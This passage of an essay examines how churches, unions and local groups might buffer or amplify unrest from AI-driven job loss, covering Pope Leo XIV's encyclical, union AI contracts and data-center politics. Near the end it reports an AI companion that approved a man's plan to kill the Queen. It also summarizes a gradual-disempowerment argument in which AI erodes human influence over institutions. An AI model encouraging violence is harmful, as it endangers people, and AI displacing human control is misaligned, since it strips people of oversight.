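People became angry before many of them lost work, which fits an argument by Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*. Jedlička thinks the biggest disruptions may come from people's expectations of AI as well as from AI itself, and compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the expected arrival of very advanced AI. The idea is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't test it. Jedlička also doesn't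 specify which people would act on their fears and which would only worry.

### Two popes on machines and work

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, which is a letter setting out teaching for the whole church. In paragraphs 151 to 156, he discusses unemployment and calls mass unemployment a calamity that the state has a special responsibility to deal with. He welcomes machines that take over dangerous or repetitive tasks, but writes that companies can't justify systematically sacrificing jobs for greater profit.

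Leo mainly argues that work is a way of taking part in society. People use it to earn a living, express themselves, form relationships and contribute to others. A rich society that employed only a small share of its people would force the rest into inactivity, and he thinks this would undermine social peace. Where work shrinks anyway, he wants societies to rethink how it is connected to citizenship, so that people without jobs can still take part. In paragraph 149, he accepts that poor people may need money in an emergency but says giving them money can't be the only response.

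Research on unemployment supports the part of this argument that says losing a job harms people beyond the loss of pay. It is less certain that forced inactivity threatens the peace, because the people of Marienthal became quieter when the mill closed. But the pope writes of a "just and stable" peace, which presumably doesn't describe a village where most families had given up hope.

In paragraph 153, Leo expects the transition to be uneven and sometimes full of conflict, with unemployment in rich countries and badly paid, insecure work elsewhere. He concludes that no single solution will suit every place, and that countries and localities need to find their own with the help of "intermediary communities". In Catholic teaching, these are the groups between the individual and the state, such as families, parishes, unions and cooperatives. Under the related principle of subsidiarity, a larger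 body should support smaller ones without taking over what they can do for themselves.

In paragraph 155, Leo credits unions, cooperatives and welfare organizations with winning better labor laws and protecting vulnerable people, but says they are "no longer sufficient by themselves". He wants politicians, unions, businesses and scientists to write shared rules quickly, including international ones, and asks unions to represent people in new kinds of work. In paragraph 156 he adds that companies should take verifiable measures to protect employment, retrain workers and give them a say at the same time as they introduce AI, because reacting after jobs are lost is not enough.

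The encyclical's judgment that local efforts are insufficient fits the historical record well. Local funds run short when many members need help at once, and Youngstown's churches couldn't raise enough money to buy a steel mill. The encyclical is weaker on enforcement, because a pope can't penalize a company that ignores him, and Leo doesn't say who should check the measures or what should happen to a company that doesn't comply.

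Leo XIV dated the letter to the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labor, and Fortune (2026) notes that he has invoked it repeatedly since choosing his name. In the 1891 encyclical, Leo XIII complained that governments had abolished the old guilds and nothing had replaced them, so workers faced their employers "isolated and helpless". He called for mutual-aid societies and above all for workingmen's unions. He wanted a union to keep a fund for sickness, old age and distress, settle disputes through a committee and, if it could, keep its members supplied with work. He also defended joining such groups as a natural right, which the state could restrict only when a group's purpose was plainly bad or dangerous.

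But Leo XIII was also afraid of unions. He suspected that secret leaders with un-Christian principles ran many of them, and he told Christian workers to form their own. He wrote that workers must never riot or damage an employer's property, and that the law should restrain agitators. He did recognize that people usually strike because their hours are too long or their pay too low, and he wanted laws to remove those causes before a conflict began. He expected religious associations to buffer unrest and many of the others to amplify it.

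Marx would also have objected to Leo XIII's statement that humanity's lot is "to suffer and to endure". Separate Catholic associations could do political harm, as Berman argues about Weimar Germany. Leo XIV supports labor unions in general and wants them to work with outsiders. His paragraphs on unemployment don't repeat Leo XIII's advice to organize separately.

The two letters differ most in how far they can count on employers needing workers. Leo XIII based his hope for harmony partly on mutual need, writing that "capital cannot do without labor, nor labor without capital". Leo XIV warns of people left stranded among the machines that have replaced them. If employers stop needing workers, they lose their selfish reason to reach a deal, and a pope has to rely on appeals to human dignity and on the law.

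### Bishops and union leaders in Rome

American union leaders welcomed the encyclical at once. Liz Shuler is president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of US unions, which has 65 affiliates. In a statement reprinted as *Pope Leo XIV’s ‘First Encyclical’ On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she called AI the biggest threat to working people in a lifetime unless society harnesses it properly, and said employers' reckless use of it had already led to surveillance, firings, injuries and deaths. She later told O’Connell (2026), in *AFL-CIO president*, that the encyclical could have come from the trade union movement.

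In June the AFL-CIO honored the pope as an ally. Its *Resolution 23 Honoring Pope Leo XIV* (2026) also mentions a "Labor Pilgrimage" to Rome, on which Chicago union members met Vatican officials and Italian labor organizations. In the Philippines, the church-backed group Church People-Workers Solidarity cited the pope's letter in May when calling for stronger protections against automation, according to Radio Veritas Asia's *Philippine Church Labor Group Urges Safeguards for Workers Amid AI Revolution* (2026). An ecumenical labor institute in Manila made a similar appeal, as the Sunday Examiner reported in *Labour groups cite Magnifica Humanitas in call for Philippine worker protections* (2026).

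Labor and church leaders from the Americas then met in Rome from September 10 to 12. Idakwo (2026), in *Sindicatos e bispos exigem voz dos trabalhadores na implementação da IA*, describes a press conference where Shuler criticized chief executives for making decisions about AI without workers' consent. She compared AI to electricity, which was dangerous until organized workers demanded safety. The Argentine union leader Gerardo Martínez summed up labor's position as accepting innovation, refusing exclusion and negotiating the transition. Bishop Daniel Flores, vice president of the US bishops' conference, said that history doesn't depend only on what powerful people decide.

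Employers' associations, development banks and universities also took part. In his address to them, *Partecipanti all'Incontro "Fratelli tutti"* (2026), Leo XIV said that no single institution could handle a responsibility of this size. Shuler said the church offers the power to bring people together and "validation" that humans should be at the center (McLellan, 2026, *At Vatican conference, labor leader critiques AI execs*).

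The meeting created linking ties, since a union president who sat with a bishop and an employers' leader can probably phone either of them. But reports of the meeting mention no binding commitments, and a laid-off bookkeeper benefits only if a parish or union local acts on it. Pearson (2026) at least tries to bring the message to ordinary members of one local AFL-CIO body in *Unions and Magnifica Humanitas Reference Guide*, which presents the encyclical alongside the federation's own principles on AI.

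Many American Catholics may not have heard this teaching. A commentary in the National Catholic Reporter argues that the US church has drifted from its era of "labor priests", who regularly joined picket lines. According to a 2022 report it cites, the dignity of work and the rights of workers are the least well known of the seven principles of Catholic social teaching. The German bishops' warnings against the Nazis reached people through their own priests, but an encyclical that few parishioners hear about would have much less effect.

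### What workers have won in writing

Shuler has argued that union contracts can protect workers from AI if the law also punishes employers heavily for misusing it, according to People's World's *AFL-CIO's Shuler*. Productivity gains from AI give workers and employers something to bargain over. In a study of 5,172 customer-support agents by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, an AI assistant raised the number of problems each agent solved per hour by 15% on average. At that rate, 100 agents can do the work of 115. Their employer could shorten everyone's hours, raise pay, take on more customers, or dismiss 13 people, since 87 agents could now handle the old workload. A union would have some influence over that choice.

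Four of the best-known agreements date from 2023.

| Agreement | Workers covered | Main terms on AI or new technology |
|---|---|---|
| Writers Guild of America and the film studios | About 11,500 screenwriters | Studios can't credit AI as a writer or require writers to use it, and must disclose AI-generated material they hand to writers |
| SAG-AFTRA and the film studios | About 160,000 members, mostly performers | Studios need consent to make a digital copy of a performer, and must pay to use it |
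| Culinary Union and three Las Vegas casino companies | About 40,000 hotel and casino workers | Advance notice, training, and severance of $2,000 per year of service for people whom technology replaces |
| Communications Workers of America and ZeniMax, a Microsoft game company | About 300 game testers | Notice when AI may affect their work, and bargaining on request |

Together these agreements covered a little over 200,000 people, or about one in 800 members of the American labor force. Other contracts also have AI clauses, but fewer than 6% of private-sector employees are in unions, so most people have no such clause. The Hollywood contracts ran only until 2026, so the unions had to renegotiate them.

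Most of the terms control how employers use AI but don't guarantee anyone a job. A studio that obeys every rule in the writers' contract can still order fewer scripts. The casino workers' severance is the closest to the dockworkers' bargain, because it pays people who lose their jobs to machines. Someone with ten years' service would get $20,000, which would help for only some months.

Shuler also points to a partnership between the AFL-CIO and Microsoft, which she says gives workers a voice in developing AI and puts in writing their right to form a union. That could lead to more contracts. But a right to organize doesn't by itself prevent layoffs, and workers who are consulted about a product can't necessarily stop it.

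### Why electricians want data centers

Some unions have good reasons to support the AI boom. Private nonresidential construction spending, excluding data centers, was almost 8% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. Spending on data centers reached a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in the sector. In northern Virginia, a local of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) has taken on hundreds of apprentices because of this work. Mills Rodrigo reports that technology companies have given construction contracts to union labor and that the building unions have fought proposals to pause construction. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March and a labor agreement for a huge data center campus in Michigan in April.

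The American Federation of Teachers also works with AI companies to train teachers to use the technology. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at the launch of Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a national pause on data centers but said the union didn't support one.

Other unions disagree in public. In August, an official of the Virginia electricians' local argued in the *New York Times* that Americans should back data centers if they want to keep using apps and streaming films. The president of a union for office and professional employees replied in the *Guardian* that labor should unite against data centers because of the technology they make possible. The two unions' members have opposing interests, since the electricians are paid to build data centers that may put the office workers out of work.

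The AFL-CIO's leaders have therefore been reluctant to side with the large majority who don't want a data center nearby. Mills Rodrigo regards this as a missed chance to lead a popular movement. Their reluctance leaves unions largely absent from the main public opposition to AI, so unions cannot restrain it or add much to it. The electricians' gains may not last, because a data center needs far fewer workers to run than to build.

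### Other faiths and neighborhood groups

Other religious groups have mostly issued statements. The Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution in 2023 that urged members neither to embrace AI uncritically nor to reject it out of fear. In 2024, leaders of several Asian religions signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics in Hiroshima. The Vatican-backed pledge calls for AI to be transparent, inclusive and accountable but includes no money for people who lose their jobs.

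Neighborhood groups have taken more practical action, though usually on problems other than job losses. In Memphis, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and residents of Boxtown, a historically Black area, campaigned against pollution from gas turbines that powered a data center owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025 the NAACP threatened to sue. A group like this has members, leaders who can negotiate and a lawful plan, which should make violence less likely according to Oberschall's theory. It could also campaign about job losses if they came, although its members might disagree about them, as the unions do.

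There is much less to report about congregations helping people displaced by AI. So few people are known to have lost their jobs to AI that a parish might have none among its members.

### Would AI job losses spread faster?

The surge in Chinese imports took about a decade, and most of the political reaction came near its end or later. AI could take over work faster, because a company can start using new software without building a factory. That speed should weaken the buffers, because unions would have less time to negotiate and more people would claim from mutual-aid funds at once.

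The historical evidence on speed is mixed. Indonesia's 1998 crisis was extremely fast, and families turned to Koran groups within months, but there was also a good deal of violence. Marienthal lost its mill suddenly and stayed calm. A fast shock therefore seems to make an institution's job harder without determining what people do.

Opposition may also slow job displacement. Cameron cites two scenarios from the economists Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek, one with widespread displacement and another in which regulation and public skepticism limit the use of AI and keep its effects on jobs manageable. If the second is realistic, voters who block data centers over their electricity bills might be giving office workers more time, though the effect will be smaller if companies build elsewhere.

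### Scattered office workers

A factory closure can put 1,000 people in one town out of work on the same day, whereas AI might take one job in each of 1,000 towns. The factory workers can meet that evening, but the others are strangers and, on Tilly's theory, would struggle to act together. Some workers are already in this position. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers whose work was highly exposed to text and image generators lost jobs and income after ChatGPT and similar products came out. This included freelancers with good records, and freelancers rarely have a union to protect them.

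Scattered job losses should make riots less likely, but they also leave people without a union's support, so withdrawal and protest voting seem more likely than organized unrest. A congregation may cope better than a union because its members come from many workplaces. When one member loses a job, the others can still pay into the collection and may know of an opening. This is a reason to expect churches to act as a buffer, at least among people who already attend.

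Graduates also have skills useful to a political movement, such as writing, organizing and raising money. Frustrated graduates were among those drawn to Egypt's Islamic revival, and they had lost expectations more than jobs. A movement that recruited large numbers of disappointed graduates could amplify unrest. This is a guess based on one fairly distant case, and no study has yet followed people who lost office jobs to AI.

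### If employers no longer need workers

If AI could do nearly all the work of a union's members, the union could still call a strike, but the employer would lose little by ignoring it. This may be the biggest difference between AI and earlier shocks.

Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument Jedlička summarizes, think the loss would go well beyond wages. As AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, people would gradually lose influence over all three, and institutions would stop serving their interests. Jedlička objects that this describes a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition, when history suggests that people would resist. But nineteenth-century artisans resisted vigorously and still mostly failed to save their trades.

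Losing leverage probably makes a union more likely to amplify unrest. A union can ask its members for restraint in return for the concessions it wins, but if it never wins any, they may leave for angrier groups. The evidence is indirect, from cases such as the European artisans and the British miners, whose government wanted the pits closed. Workers would still have their votes and could use them to get income or legal protection they couldn't win from an employer.

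For now, with unemployment at 4%, most employers still need people. Electricians have gained leverage from AI because companies can't build data centers without them. West Coast dockworkers negotiated their deal while handling cargo still took large crews, which suggests that other unions should negotiate before the technology can replace their members.

### Online groups and AI companions

Scattered workers can find one another on internet forums and get an explanation for a layoff and company at any hour, much as workers once did at a lodge. But most forums have no strike fund and no officer who can make a deal and persuade members to accept it. In Granovetter's model, a union can stop a riot by keeping its members at home together. A forum can spread the location of a riot to thousands of people but has much less power than a union to keep them at home.

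The best evidence that online networks can amplify violence comes from Germany. *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, by Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021), found that when hostile posts about refugees surged on Facebook, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where more people used the site. The link weakened during local internet or Facebook outages, which the towns' politics alone can't easily explain. The study was about migration, so it doesn't show that job loss would produce the same anger.

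AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners, are a different kind of rival to a church or club. They provide company but no fellow members with whom to organize a protest or a food bank. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI published a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. Those who used it more each day tended to end up lonelier and to spend less time with other people. The researchers didn't assign people to heavy or light use, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use.

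If AI companions keep unemployed people at home, they are more likely to increase withdrawal than unrest. A chatbot can also encourage someone who is already dangerous. In 2021 a young man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, after an AI companion had responded approvingly to his plan. He was seriously mentally ill, and a single case can't show how common such encouragement is. For most people out of work, the more likely harm is that they stop going to places where somebody might tell them about a job. Kashner and Pienkny think people heard about jobs this way in Baptist churches.
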